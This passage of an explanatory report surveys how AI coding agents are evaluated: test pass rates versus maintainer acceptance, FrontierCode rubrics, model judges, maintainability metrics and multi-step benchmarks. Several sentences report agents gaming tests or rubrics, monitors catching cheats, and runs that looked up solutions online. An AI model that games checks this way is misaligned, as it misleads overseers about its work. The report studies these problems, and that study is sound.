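METR also converted the scores into time horizons. A model's time horizon is the time a person needs for tasks that the model completes successfully half the time. Claude Sonnet 4.5 had a horizon of about 50 minutes when success meant passing the tests, and about 8 minutes when it meant a maintainer would accept the change. For GPT-5, the horizons were 39 minutes and 2 minutes. These estimates are rough and partly extrapolated, because SWE-bench Verified has few very short or very long tasks.

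### Is the gap growing?

The evidence that maintainer scores rise more slowly than test scores is weak. They rose 9.6 points a year more slowly, with a standard error of 5.5, which misses the usual 5% threshold for statistical significance. When METR counted only models that were the best available at release, which excluded GPT-5, the difference fell to 4.1 points a year with a standard error of 12.1. On scikit-learn, maintainer scores rose faster than test scores. METR calls the trend only suggestive.

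### What METR's study leaves open

The agents had one attempt, whereas a human contributor who forgets a project's naming rule gets a comment, corrects the name and resubmits. A comment or a better prompt would probably have solved many of the agents' quality problems, and METR says it isn't claiming a limit on what agents can do. The human patches were finished versions, so the study isn't a fair comparison of people and AI.

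Blinding was also imperfect. Maintainers might have remembered human patches that the project had merged, or recognised an AI's style. If they recognised human patches and judged them more leniently, the 68% baseline is too high and the adjusted AI scores are too low.

The tasks were small, with reference solutions that changed about 17 lines on average. The average in METR's 2025 comparison was over 500, which is one reason not to compare the two studies' results directly. All the patches came from one harness, in runs that predate Epoch AI's upgrade. The newest model tested dates from September 2025, so the figures don't directly measure the models of late 2026. A maintainer who accepts a change is partly predicting that the code won't cause trouble later, and checking that prediction takes a different kind of test.

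### Writing the maintainer's standards down

Hiring maintainers to review every new model's patches would be slow and expensive. In *Introducing FrontierCode*, Lu, Pan and colleagues (2026) had maintainers list in advance what would make them reject a patch, so that programs and models could check any number of patches against the list. They work at Cognition, which sells the coding agent Devin.

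More than 20 maintainers of 36 open-source projects built 150 tasks and spent over 40 hours on each. The task descriptions are about a third as long as those in SWE-Bench Pro. An agent also gets the project's testing and style rules, and has to infer the rest from the code, as a human contributor would.

Each task has a rubric, a list of weighted criteria. A criterion is a blocker if a maintainer would not accept a patch that fails it. Correct behaviour is an example, as is speed on some tasks. A non-blocker is something a maintainer would like but might not insist on, such as readability. A patch that fails any blocker scores zero. Otherwise, its score is the weighted share of the rubric that it satisfies. The table shows the ways to check a criterion.

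| Method | What the grader does | What it checks |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary tests | Adds hidden tests to the project and runs them | Correct behaviour |
| Commands | Runs the project's build, style checks and existing tests | Clean code that breaks nothing |
| Agent's tests on the old code | Runs the tests the agent wrote against the unfixed project, where they must fail | Whether those tests detect the problem |
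| Scope limits | Compares the patch with limits on files, size and location | Changes that nobody asked for |
| Adapted tests | Has a model fit the tests to the agent's code, then runs them | Correct behaviour when many designs are valid |
| Model review | Has a model judge the patch against a written criterion | Style, design and readability |

Running the agent's tests on the old code catches a common kind of useless test. Suppose an agent repairs Version 3 of `report_lines` and submits a test that reads `may.txt`, which ends with a line break. Version 3 passes that test too, so the test doesn't detect the bug and doesn't meet the criterion. A test that reads a file with no final line break would meet it. The method is weaker for new features, because any test that calls a function that doesn't exist yet will fail on the old code, however little it checks.

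Evaluators can limit a patch's scope by listing the files it may touch, capping the number of changed lines, or using a model to check that the change stays inside one function. These limits catch patches that fix one bug but also tidy three other files, which gives the maintainer more to read.

Adapted tests are meant to prevent false failures like the one in the Pylint task, where the hidden tests required a function name that the description never gave. Cognition's mutagent tool uses a language model to edit the tests, or sometimes the program, so that the names match the agent's choices. The edited tests then run normally, but the model's edits could hide a real failure.

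The task writers also tested their own rubrics. Each tried to get a passing score with a wrong or lazy solution, then wrote a valid solution unlike the reference one to see whether the rubric would reject it. They wrote four more solutions meant to earn different scores. Cognition had Devin look for further ways to cheat, and one of its researchers reviewed every task.

### The LOG_WARNING task

One published task comes from a C++ project that works with JSON schemas, which describe what a data file may contain. The program prints warnings from many places. The task is to write one helper, `LOG_WARNING()`, that adds the prefix "warning:" and always prints to standard error (the channel for messages rather than results), and then to use it for every warning.

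The catch is in warnings that run over several lines. Here are two ways to write one, with made-up messages:

```cpp
// Every line goes through the helper
LOG_WARNING() << "This removes identifiers.\n"
              << "Other schemas may break.\n";

// Only the first line does
LOG_WARNING() << "This removes identifiers.\n";
std::cerr << "Other schemas may break.\n";
```

`std::cerr` is C++'s name for standard error, so both versions print the same text to the same place today. Any test of the program's output would therefore pass or fail both. Claude Opus 4.8 consistently wrote the second version, which failed a blocker.

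The maintainer's reason is that somebody may later change `LOG_WARNING()` to write to a file. The first version would then send the whole warning there, while the second would send only the first line and leave the rest on the screen. This is the same kind of fault as the copied check in Version 5. Still, another maintainer might accept the patch with a comment or fix the line themselves. If the evaluation treats this fault as a blocker, the patch scores zero because of one reviewer's threshold.

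### What a score of 13.4% means

FrontierCode has three nested sets of tasks. Extended contains all 150, Main the hardest 100 and Diamond the hardest 50. In June 2026 Claude Opus 4.8 had the best score on Diamond, 13.4%. Hyrax's *FrontierCode* (2026), a blog post by a company that sells automated code fixes, concludes that maintainers would reject the other 86.6% of the model's pull requests.

That misreads the score. Suppose a model makes ten attempts. Six fail a blocker and score zero, and the other four clear every blocker and earn 80%, 70%, 60% and 50% of the rubric's weight. The score is the average over all ten, 26%, but the pass rate, the share that cleared every blocker, is 40%. In general,

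score = pass rate × average mark of the passing patches

A score of 13.4% equals the pass rate only if every passing patch scored 100%. If the passing patches averaged 70%, the pass rate was about 19%, and if they averaged 50%, it was about 27%. The failure rate was therefore at most 86.6%. Cognition publishes the pass rate separately, and that is the figure to quote in claims about mergeable patches.

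The 13.4% also covers only the hardest third of the benchmark. Because the sets are nested, the scores on the easier tasks can be calculated. Claude Opus 4.8 scored 34.3% on Main and 51.8% on Extended, and Kimi K2.6, the best open model, scored 16% and 37%.

| Tasks | Claude Opus 4.8 | Kimi K2.6 |
|---|---|---|
| Hardest 50 (Diamond) | 13.4% | 3.8% |
| Next 50 | about 55% | about 28% |
| Easiest 50 | about 87% | about 79% |

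The last two rows are approximate because Cognition ran each model five times at every effort setting and reported only the best setting, which may differ between task sets. Even so, the same model on the same benchmark can score 13% or 87% depending on which tasks are counted. None of these figures is an estimate of how often a maintainer would accept an agent's everyday work.

### From version 1.1 to 2.0

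Cognition's *FrontierCode 2.0* (2026), published in October, introduced a harder version of the benchmark. Compared with version 1.1, it draws on 55% more repositories, its reference solutions change 67% more files and 89% more lines, and its tasks have 43% more blockers. Many of the new criteria concern what Cognition calls thoroughness, meaning unstated requirements that an agent should infer. For instance, if the description reports a bug in one part of the program and a sibling part has the same bug, the agent should fix both.

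| Model | Version 1.1 | Version 2.0 | Drop in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 54.6% | 45.5% | 9.1 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 53.3% | 42.8% | 10.5 |
| Grok 4.7 | 47.6% | 28.6% | 19.0 |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 47.5% | 26.3% | 21.2 |
| Muse Wonder 1.0 | 47.0% | 24.3% | 22.7 |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 43.9% | 19.3% | 24.6 |
| SWE-2 | 50.0% | 23.9% | 26.1 |
| Kimi K3 | 44.2% | 17.7% | 26.5 |

In November, Anthropic's announcement of Claude Fable 5.2 gave that model 49.1% on version 2.0, the best score in the company's comparison.

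The gaps between models are wider in the new version. Claude Opus 5.5 led Kimi K3 by 10.4 points on version 1.1 and by 27.8 on version 2.0. Adding blockers would widen the gap somewhat even if nothing else changed. Suppose a strong model clears each blocker 95% of the time and a weaker one 90%, independently of the others. With seven blockers per task, the models clear all of them 70% and 48% of the time, a gap of 22 points. With ten, which is 43% more, the rates are 60% and 35%, a gap of 25 points. The tasks also became larger, so we can't tell from the published figures how much of each drop comes from stricter grading and how much from harder work.

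The scores measure a model together with its harness, as SWE-bench scores do. According to Epoch AI's *FrontierCode 1.1*, the models ran in different harnesses, including Claude Code, Codex, mini-SWE-agent and Devin. The grader gave a zero to any run it flagged for looking up the solution online.

### Objections to FrontierCode

Cognition keeps the tasks private to keep them out of training data, so outsiders can inspect little beyond the LOG_WARNING task and can't audit the benchmark. OpenAI, Datacurve and others found faults affecting a large part of SWE-Bench Pro because they could read its tasks and run its tests. Cognition found faults in its own source material, and in 80% of the version 2.0 tasks its reference solution differs from the patch that the project merged. These differences may reflect careful work, or they may mean that the benchmark's standard has moved away from what the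 projects accepted.

Cognition also has a commercial interest, because it sells an agent that competes with some of those it ranks. The rankings don't look slanted, since models from Anthropic and OpenAI lead, but the company's claims about its benchmark deserve more caution. Lu and colleagues say that FrontierCode has an 81% lower false-positive rate than SWE-Bench Pro, and elsewhere in the same post that it makes 81% fewer misclassification errors than other leading benchmarks. The second claim is much broader, because it also covers correct patches that a grader rejects. Both claims rest on Cognition's own analysis.

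The hardest objection to answer is that these judgements depend on taste. The Context's *FrontierCode* (2026) argues that the checking makes subjective judgement more consistent and traceable but not objective, because a group of maintainers and Cognition researchers still decides what good code is. In METR's baseline, maintainers rejected 32% of the patches that their own projects had merged, so a rubric written by one maintainer would probably fail some patches that a colleague would accept. Still, a project's own maintainers are the right people to set its standards, and a written rubric lets others see where they disagree.

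A direct check would be to give a sample of the graded patches to another maintainer of the same project, who hasn't seen the rubric, and compare the verdicts. Lu and colleagues report no such comparison.

### How far to trust a model as judge

They also don't report how often the model that reviews code quality agrees with human reviewers. That figure would need some care to interpret. Suppose a maintainer accepts 40 of 100 patches. A judge that rejects everything agrees with the maintainer on 60 of them, without having read any. Cohen's kappa, a standard measure of agreement, corrects for this:

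κ = (observed agreement − agreement expected by chance) / (1 − agreement expected by chance)

If a maintainer and a judge each accept 40 of 100 patches, they would be expected to agree on 52% of them by chance (0.4 × 0.4 + 0.6 × 0.6). If they agree on 76, kappa is (0.76 − 0.52)/(1 − 0.52) = 0.5. A judge that rejects every patch has a kappa of zero.

A judge's agreement with a maintainer should be compared with how often maintainers agree with each other. If each reviewer independently had a 68% chance of accepting any human patch in METR's study, two reviewers would agree on a patch only 56% of the time (0.68² + 0.32²). Real reviewers surely agree more often than that, because some patches are clearly better than others. But a judge that agrees with one maintainer 75% of the time may be doing as well as a second maintainer would. Checking this requires at least two people to review the same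 patches.

Most of the evidence from 2025 and 2026 concerns questions with a right answer, where models do fairly well but miss the harder cases. In ImpossibleBench, models acting as monitors caught most of the cheats in short contest programs but far fewer in whole repositories. Deciding whether to merge a change also requires judging it within a repository, so the repository result is probably the better guide to how well models would do it.

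OpenAI's audit of SWE-Bench Pro came closer to a direct comparison because agents and engineers reviewed the same tasks separately. The two groups found similar numbers of broken tasks, but the engineers named weak tests as the main problem more than twice as often. Noticing what a test fails to check is much like noticing that a patch is incomplete.

Matters of taste are even harder to judge. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which summarises a report by MIT Technology Review, says that models did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments in METR's latest tests. Judging code, like judging philosophy, can require weighing reasons that no program can check. A model judge in a mergeability test is therefore most believable on narrow questions, such as whether a patch reuses an existing helper, and least believable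 on whether the design is good.

### Checkable and open-ended work

METR's 24-point gap bears on the wider question of whether AI improves faster at work that a program can check. A company can run tests millions of times during training at little cost, while getting a maintainer's opinion is slow and expensive, so one would expect models to improve faster at passing tests than at writing code maintainers would accept. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated* found that progress had sped up on three measures concentrated in programming and mathematics, where a program can check the answers, but warns that progress on harder-to-check work may not have sped up in the same way.

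In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) see "a growing chasm" between AI's performance on verifiable tasks and on open-ended ones. They support this with an experiment in which agents carried out AI research and wrote papers that expert reviewers rejected.

Ten days later, METR researchers Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) published an update that seems to point the other way, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*. They report that time horizons on mostly software tasks are doubling about every 3.6 months, and that public models reach time horizons of up to 27 hours on new tasks with checkable answers. They also found that models are improving on tasks that are hard to score.

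The two positions are more compatible than they appear, because the gap between checkable and open-ended tasks can grow while models improve at both. If a model's score rises from 50% to 90% on checkable tasks and from 10% to 30% on open-ended ones, the gap widens from 40 points to 60 even though the open-ended score has tripled. METR's update also contains results that Kapoor and colleagues would expect. Newsroom America reports that METR staff scored AI safety and capability tests that models had designed, and judged none of them useful. Kapoor told MIT Technology Review that he wasn't surprised, and welcomed the move towards more creative evaluations.

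Evidence from inside companies also suggests a large gap. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compares time horizons that forecasters extrapolated from benchmark scores with figures that OpenAI and Google published on their own staff's work. At an 80% success rate, the extrapolated horizons were 33 times as long as OpenAI's and 41 times as long as Google's. Part of the gap may come from the extrapolation, since the extrapolated horizons are not METR's own measurements, and these figures don't show that the gap is growing.

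There is good evidence that agents' code passes tests more often than it passes review, but not that the gap is growing, at least for small fixes up to late 2025. Showing growth requires scoring the same work by both tests and review at several dates. METR's March study did this for code, and its trend depended on whether GPT-5 was in the sample.

Work can also move from one kind to the other. Reviewers had to check by eye whether a warning's second line goes through the helper until a maintainer wrote that requirement into a rubric, and now a program or model can check it on every attempt. Such rubrics are expensive, at over 40 hours per task, but a company could train on them as it already trains on tests. Mergeability scores might then rise as quickly as test scores did. Some of the rise might come from agents learning to satisfy the rubric without writing code that a maintainer wants,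 as they have learned to do with tests. Only fresh reviews by people who haven't seen the rubric would distinguish this from real improvement.

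## Measuring how easy the code is to change later

Evaluators can estimate how easy code will be to change by counting features that often accompany maintenance problems, such as long functions and copied lines. They can also have a person or an agent make the next change and record what happens. This second method is closer to the ISO definition of maintainability, but evaluators often rely on counting because it takes seconds and works on any code.

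### What static measures count

A static measure uses only the text of a program, without running it. The best known is cyclomatic complexity, the count of independent routes through a function. Suppose the library from the mutation-testing example has added rules for DVDs and students:

```python
def fee(days, member, student, item):
    if member:
        return 0
    if item == "dvd" and days > 7:
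        return 2
    if days > 30 and not student:
        return 5
    return 0
```

The count starts at 1 and goes up by 1 for each `if` and each `and`, which gives 6 here. Some tools ignore `and` and would report 4, so published figures are comparable only if the same tool produced them.

Other common measures are length, duplication (the share of lines that repeat other code) and code smells, which are patterns that programmers have learned to distrust, such as deeply nested conditions. Composite scores combine several measures. The Maintainability Index uses length, cyclomatic complexity and counts of operators and operands. CodeHealth, from the company CodeScene, starts each file at 10 points and subtracts some for each of more than 25 kinds of smell.

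The evidence that these numbers predict maintenance effort is mostly correlational. Borg, Hewett and colleagues (2025), in *Echoes of AI*, cite their earlier findings that files with low CodeHealth take more work to maintain, have more defects and take newcomers longer to learn. The lead author works at CodeScene. Such correlations don't show that cleaning up a file would make it easier to change, because a difficult task can make a file both messy and hard to change.

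In *Does Code Cleanliness Affect Coding Agents?*, Trivedi and Schmitt (2026) tested for a causal effect by changing the code while keeping its behaviour the same. They made six pairs of repositories. For three pairs, agents took a tidy project and added faults typical of unreviewed code, such as duplicated logic, dead code and helper functions folded back into their callers. For the other three, agents cleaned up a messy project. In one pair, a static analyser gave 94 warnings for the clean version and 2,825 for the messy one. Claude Code, running Claude Sonnet 4.6, then did each of 33 tasks ten times on the clean version and ten times on the messy one, for a total of 660 runs.

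The agent passed 91.3% of the hidden tests on clean code and 92.1% on messy code, so cleanliness made no difference to success. But on clean code, the agent read 7.1% fewer tokens, wrote 8.5% fewer, and went back 34% less often to files it had already edited. These reductions came from tasks that spanned several modules. On tasks inside one dense function, the clean version took slightly more tokens to read, because the clean-up had spread the logic over more places. Trivedi and Schmitt work at SonarSource, which sells the analyser that defined "clean", so the lack of any effect on success goes against their employer's interest. However, the agent passed over 90% of the tests on both versions, which left little room for a difference to show.

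None of this evidence isolates the effect of duplication. The reason to count it is the danger illustrated by the copied check in Version 5 of `report_lines`. Duplication counters look for code with the same structure, so they can miss a second check that does the same job but is structured differently.

Static scores can also get worse after a change meant to improve the code. *Do AI Agents Really Improve Code Readability?* (2026) examined commits in which agents tried to make code more readable, mostly by simplifying logic and explaining it better. The code became longer and its Maintainability Index fell. Either the commits didn't make the code more readable or the index didn't capture the improvement, and only a test with readers could show which.

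### Human and AI functions compared at scale

We can also use static measures to compare human and AI code in bulk. For *What is the Difference Between Me and You?*, Improta, Liguori and Cotroneo (2026) collected Python, Java and C functions from more than 34,000 open-source repositories. They gave each function's written description to OpenAI's GPT models, DeepSeek-Coder and Qwen2.5-Coder, which wrote their own versions. This produced 787,562 sets of human and AI functions for the same job.

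In Python, Java and C, the AI functions had about half the lines and half the cyclomatic complexity of the human ones, and they were more like one another in style. Static analysers tended to find simple, repetitive faults in the AI code, such as unused parameters, while the human code had the problems of old, much-edited projects. In Python and Java, the AI code had more security warnings, and more severe ones. In C, the human code had more of the severe memory-safety warnings.

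The AI functions do much better on the usual counts, but this doesn't show that they are easier to maintain. The human functions came from working projects and had probably gained handling for cases that their descriptions never mention, while the models had only the descriptions. A function that leaves out half of the error handling is shorter and simpler, so it scores better on static measures. Improta and colleagues also found that complexity measures gave little information once they accounted for length.

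The models in the main comparison are old, so Improta and colleagues also tested Claude Opus 4.8 on 600 tasks from CQBench, a benchmark they built from 27,346 of the functions. The analysers found defects in about two thirds of its answers and security problems in about one third. They chose the CQBench tasks for being prone to such problems, so these rates don't apply to ordinary code.

### Checks for a single design decision

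A general count doesn't show whether a patch fits the design of the project around it. *Needle in the Repo* (Zhu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) instead checks for specific design decisions. It uses 21 small C++ projects, each with a task that has a tempting shortcut and a better solution that fits the existing structure. The projects cover nine concerns, including whether a change stays in one place, whether it reuses existing code, and whether a module depends only on what it needs. Ten projects involve a single change. In the other eleven, the agent gets a series of requests and starts each one from the code it wrote for the last. Hidden tests check behaviour, and a separate program looks for signs of the shortcut.

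In one project, an agent must extend an `add` function to whole numbers, then to two kinds of decimal number, then to very large whole numbers. Of the 23 combinations of model and set-up that Zhu and colleagues tested, 17 wrote a separate copy of the function for each type. C++ also allows a template, a single definition that the compiler adapts to any type. Both solutions pass every test, but only the template would support another new type without changes.

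The systems, built on GPT, Claude, Gemini and Qwen models, passed 36.2% of the projects on average, and the best passed 57.1%. The pass rate was 53.5% for single changes and 20.6% for series of changes. Dependency control was the hardest concern, with a pass rate of 4.3%.

Most of those failures included a failed functional test. Of the 483 outcomes, 64 passed all the functional tests but failed the structural check. Adding the 36.2% that passed both, about half of the outcomes passed the functional tests, and roughly 27% of those failed the structural check. That 27% is the better estimate of how often working code has a design fault that tests miss, at least in projects built to tempt an agent into taking shortcuts.

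The structural checks also reflect somebody's taste. A C++ programmer might reasonably prefer four one-line copies of `add` to a template. The checks also search the text for patterns, such as a particular conversion function outside the file where it belongs, so they could reject a good solution that nobody anticipated.

### Many changes in a row

A bad design decision should make later changes harder, so three benchmarks from 2026 make agents keep working on code they have already changed. One of them, EvoClaw (since renamed SWE-Milestone), is the benchmark Ding tested for unstated names.

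| | SlopCodeBench | SWE-CI | SWE-Milestone (EvoClaw) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | An empty folder | A real Python project | A real project, in one of five languages |
| Sequence | 36 problems with 3 to 8 steps, 196 steps in all | 100 tasks with up to 20 rounds | 98 stages in 7 projects |
| Source of each request | A specification written by hand | A second agent that reads the failing tests | The project's own history |
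| Models tested | 15 | 20 | 12 |

*SlopCodeBench* (Orlanski, Roy and colleagues, 2026) specifies only what the program should do, so the agent chooses the design and has to build on it as the requirements grow. One problem asks for a code search tool that first handles Python files, then adds JavaScript and C++, searches by structure, automatic fixes, and finally Go, Rust and Java. An agent that built Python into every part of the first version has a lot to rewrite. At each step the agent starts fresh, with the new specification and the existing code but without the earlier conversation or the tests.

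No model completed any of the 36 problems. GPT-5.5 did best, passing every test on 14.8% of the steps. That measure is strict because the tests for each step include those for all the earlier ones, so a mistake in the second step can make every later step fail. But even counting only the core tests for each step's new features, the share of steps that models passed fell from 64.6% at the start to 35.5% at the end.

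Orlanski and colleagues measured the code at every step too. Verbosity is the share of lines that are duplicates or match one of 137 patterns of wasteful code. Structural erosion measures how much of a program's complexity sits in its most tangled functions. Each function gets a mass:

mass = cyclomatic complexity × √(lines of code)

Erosion is the share of the total mass in functions with a complexity above 10. Suppose a program has one function with a complexity of 16 and 100 lines, and two with a complexity of 4 and 25 lines each. The masses are 160, 20 and 20, so erosion is 160/200, or 80%. Erosion can change abruptly at the cut-off, since a program whose functions all have a complexity of exactly 10 scores zero.

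Erosion rose in 77% of the runs and verbosity in 75.5%. In one problem, the main function that Claude Opus 4.7 wrote grew from 38 lines to 240 over eight steps. The function handled seven options with seven nearly identical pairs of branches, and the model never moved the repeated code into a helper.

For comparison, the researchers measured 473 human-maintained Python repositories. Erosion averaged 0.68 in the agents' code and 0.34 in the repositories, and verbosity averaged 0.44 and 0.19. Erosion also rose about five times as fast per step in the agents' code as per commit in the repositories, and verbosity rose nearly seven times as fast. But these rates aren't directly comparable, because a benchmark step adds a whole feature to a small program, while a commit to a real repository may change only a few lines. The verbosity comparison is also biased against agents, because the researchers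 wrote the 137 patterns partly from faults they had seen in agents' code.

An instruction to avoid typical bad habits made the code much tidier but no more successful. GPT-5.5's erosion fell from 0.49 to 0.21, but the share of steps on which it passed every test also fell, from 14.8% to 9.2%. Averaged over the models tested, the instruction did not slow the decline from step to step. Erosion is probably not the main reason that later steps fail, since halving it did not help.

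*SWE-CI* (Chen, Xu and colleagues, 2026) gives AI agents an old version of a real project to develop toward a later version, on average 233 days and 71 commits ahead. In each round, an "architect" agent reads the tests that the later version passes and the current code fails, then writes at most five requirements for a "programmer" agent to implement. Neither agent may run the tests.

The score for each round depends on how many of the later version's tests the current code passes. Let n be that number, n₀ the number at the start and n* the number for the later version. The normalized change is:

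a = (n − n₀) / (n* − n₀) if n is at least n₀

a = (n − n₀) / n₀ if n is smaller

If the starting code passes 40 tests and the later version passes 100, code that passes 70 scores 0.5, and code that passes only 30 scores −0.25. EvoScore is a weighted average of the scores for rounds 1 to N:

EvoScore = (γa₁ + γ²a₂ + … + γᴺa_N) / (γ + γ² + … + γᴺ)

When γ = 1, every round counts equally, and larger values of γ give later rounds more weight. Suppose one agent scores 0.2, 0.6 and 1.0 over three rounds and another scores 0.8, 0.6 and 0.4. Both average 0.6 when γ = 1. When γ = 2, the weights are 2, 4 and 8, and the scores become 0.77 and 0.51.

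Newer models scored higher than older ones from the same company, and the Claude Opus models led throughout. As γ rose, models from MiniMax, OpenAI and DeepSeek fell in the rankings, while Kimi, GLM and Qwen models climbed. Most models got through a whole task without a regression less than a quarter of the time, and only two Claude Opus models did so more than half the time.

The evidence that regressions become more frequent in later rounds is weak. They did for 12 of the 20 models, which is close to what chance would produce. Later rounds also include the requirements that the agents couldn't meet earlier, so slower progress may reflect harder requirements as well as worse code.

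SWE-CI also shows how much the result can depend on the choice of static measure. On the tasks they solved, 15 of the 20 models beat the human code on Pylint's score, which mainly reflects style. All 20 scored worse than the human code on the Maintainability Index, even though their patches were shorter.

*SWE-Milestone* (Deng, Chen and colleagues, 2026) uses agents to group a project's past commits into stages, each with one coherent goal, and to work out which stages depend on which. The tested agent receives each stage after finishing its prerequisites, and always continues from its own code. Deng and colleagues also tested agents on each stage separately, starting from the project's real code.

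The score combines recall and precision. Recall is the share of the new tests that the agent makes pass. Precision is the number of tests fixed plus 1, divided by the number fixed plus the number broken plus 1. An agent that fixes 15 of 20 new tests but breaks 15 old ones has a recall of 0.75 and a precision of 16/31, or 0.52.

Models scored over 80% on separate stages, but when they worked through the stages in sequence, the best score was 38.0%, by Claude Opus 4.6. On scikit-learn, Claude Sonnet 4.6 fell from 93.2% to 21.1%. The agents added features at a nearly steady rate but kept breaking old ones. In later stages, a growing share of Opus 4.6's failures came from faults in its own earlier work. Some of those faults may be wrong guesses at the unstated names that Ding found.

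### Separating leftover bugs from awkward code

A drop like the one on scikit-learn, or the one in Gupta's chains of requests, can reflect both bugs in the inherited code and difficulty extending it. Only the second problem concerns maintainability, and it can occur even when the code works perfectly.

Patel, Hou and colleagues (2026), in *Is Agent Code Less Maintainable Than Human Code?*, came closest to separating them. Their method, CodeThread, turns an ordinary benchmark task into two:

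1. It empties the functions that the original fix would later change, leaving only their names and inputs.
2. An agent rewrites the emptied functions. CodeThread keeps the result only if it passes all the tests for existing behaviour and has not already solved the original task.
3. An agent then attempts the original task twice, once on the rewritten code and once on the human code.

Patel and colleagues applied this to 1,377 tasks from SWE-bench Verified, SWE-Bench Pro and two other benchmarks, using Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-5, GLM 4.7 and MiniMax M2.5. They highlight a drop in success rate of "up to 13.1%" on agent-written code, which is the largest drop among the 16 combinations of model and benchmark. The success rate was lower on agent-written code in 12 combinations, the same in one and higher in three.

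Their results by task type allow a fairer average over the 406 tasks that all four models shared. On these, success was about 5.5 percentage points lower on agent-written code than on human code. GLM 4.7 lost 9.6 points, Claude and MiniMax lost about 6 each, and GPT-5 solved exactly as many tasks on its own code as on human code. So when the inherited code passes its tests, the penalty for one round is much smaller than the drops in the long sequences, where bugs also accumulate.

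The researchers compared the tasks that an agent solved only on human code with those it solved only on agent code. None of the four static measures of the inherited code, including cyclomatic complexity and length, helped predict which group a task belonged to. Changes in how the code handled bad input or errors did help, raising the odds that the agent succeeded only on the human version by a factor of 1.83 (95% confidence interval 1.15 to 2.92).

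Suppose an agent rewrites `report_lines` so that it returns an empty list for a missing file instead of raising an error. If no test covers missing files, the rewrite passes the tests. Later, someone asks for a "report not found" page, and the obvious way to build it is to catch the error, which no longer occurs. A complexity count can't reveal the problem, because the new code is as short and simple as the old.

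Even this explains only part of the penalty. Patel and colleagues had a model trace individual failures, and it linked 20.6% of them to a changed input or error rule that was still in the code. They did not isolate a cause for most of the others.

### People extending code written with AI help

*Echoes of AI* studied the same question with human developers. In the first phase of the experiment, volunteers added a feature to a small Java web application for finding recipes, with or without AI assistants. In the second phase, new volunteers each received one of these solutions at random and added another feature without AI. Of the 151 people who finished, 95% were professional developers. In the second phase, 40 participants extended AI-assisted code and 35 extended unassisted code.

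Borg and colleagues registered their plan in advance and measured four outcomes of the second phase:

| Outcome | AI-assisted original | Unassisted original | Difference (95% confidence interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Median time to finish | 136 minutes | 173 minutes | −37 minutes (−90 to +38) |
| Mean CodeHealth, from 1 to 10 | 8.49 | 8.44 | +0.05 (−0.03 to +0.12) |
| Median test coverage | 70% | 70% | 0 points (−1 to +1) |
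| Mean self-rated productivity, out of 5 | 3.95 | 4.06 | −0.10 (−0.40 to +0.10) |

None of the differences was statistically significant. That is reassuring for test coverage and CodeHealth, where the intervals are narrow, but the interval for time is wide. It runs from about half the usual time to about a fifth more, so AI-assisted code could be considerably easier to extend or somewhat harder. Borg and colleagues wanted 128 people in the second phase but had 75, which gave them only a 57% chance of detecting a medium-sized effect.

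The times are also rough. Nearly half of all participants took breaks, and the researchers replaced many of the recorded times with the participants' own estimates. Only a third of the people assigned to the second phase submitted a working solution, and anyone who gave up because the code was too confusing would be missing from the timing data.

One possible warning sign in the code itself is that people who extended AI-assisted code made an already complex function more complex in 22 of 40 cases, compared with 11 of 35 for unassisted code. But they also simplified such functions more often, and with this many comparisons, some differences will appear by chance.

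The closest later experiment, CodeThread, used agents both to write the code and to extend it. Patel and colleagues considered having people extend the agents' code, but judged that recruiting enough developers was out of scope. A randomized trial with people in that role would show whether the result of *Echoes of AI* still holds for code that agents write on their own.

### Why the results differ

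The participants in *Echoes of AI* mostly used GitHub Copilot, ChatGPT or Cursor in late 2024. None handed the whole task to an autonomous agent, and they decided what to keep. One participant with 30 years' experience described constantly reminding the assistant to follow current practice and pointing out poor code until it produced something better. In the three sequence benchmarks, no person reads the code between steps.

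The number of rounds of changes probably matters most. *Echoes of AI* and CodeThread each tested one further change; the first found no clear effect and the second found a modest one. If each round lowered the chance of success by 5% of its current value, ten rounds would lower it by about 40%, but nobody has measured whether the effect compounds this way when the inherited code is correct.

The studies also differ in the feedback that developers and agents get. Borg and colleagues gave volunteers acceptance tests to pass and counted only the solutions that passed. Agents in SWE-CI can't run tests, and those in SlopCodeBench never see the hidden tests. In a well-tested project, automated tests would catch many regressions before the next change began, so these two benchmarks probably exaggerate how quickly faults accumulate there. They may be reasonably accurate for a project with few tests.

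The difference in project size supports the same conclusion. The recipe application had about 2,500 lines, which one developer can read in a sitting. The average stage in SWE-Milestone changes 27 files of a large project, where it is much easier to break something without noticing.

The benchmarks showed more problems even though they used newer models, so the age of the models doesn't explain the gap. Newer models also don't always write tidier code. In SlopCodeBench, erosion fell from 0.73 with GPT-5.2 Codex to 0.49 with GPT-5.5, but rose from 0.70 with Claude Opus 4.5 to 0.76 with Opus 4.7.

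### If agents do the maintenance

Much of the advice about clean code exists because people forget things and tire of reading. An agent can read a 250-line function in seconds and doesn't tire of repetition. Some argue that if agents are going to maintain the code, readability for humans will matter less and effort spent on it is wasted.

Some of the evidence suggests that tidier code does not help agents succeed more often. Trivedi and Schmitt's agent succeeded as often on messy code as on clean code, but used 7 to 8% more tokens on the messy code. The tidier code in SlopCodeBench was no more correct, and the static measures in CodeThread did not predict which version an agent could extend. If the only benefit of a clean-up is a slightly smaller token bill, it may not be worth doing.

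Some evidence points the other way. Borg, Tornhill and colleagues (2026), in *Code for Machines, Not Just Humans*, had language models restructure 5,000 Python files from programming contests. The models were more likely to preserve a file's behaviour if it had a high CodeHealth score. This is only an association, some of the researchers work for the company that sells the score, and contest programs are much smaller than the projects Trivedi and Schmitt used.

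But the argument equates maintainability with readability. Agents also have to know what behavior the existing code guarantees, such as which errors it raises, and which other parts rely on that behavior. They fail at this when they extend their own work. In SWE-Milestone, they keep adding features while breaking old ones, and in CodeThread, an unnoticed change to error handling was the clearest sign of trouble in the inherited code. The problem remains when agents are the maintainers, but attention shifts from function length to testing error cases and keeping each rule in one place, so that an agent can't update one copy and miss another.

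The premise is also not yet true, since people still do about 83% of the maintenance on AI-generated files, according to *To What Extent Does Agent-generated Code Require Maintenance?* (2026). Even where agents make most changes, someone has to step in when the agents get stuck, and the sequence benchmarks suggest that this happens after faults have piled up. That person would be reading the code for the first time, when it is in its worst state. None of these experiments measures how long the repair would take.

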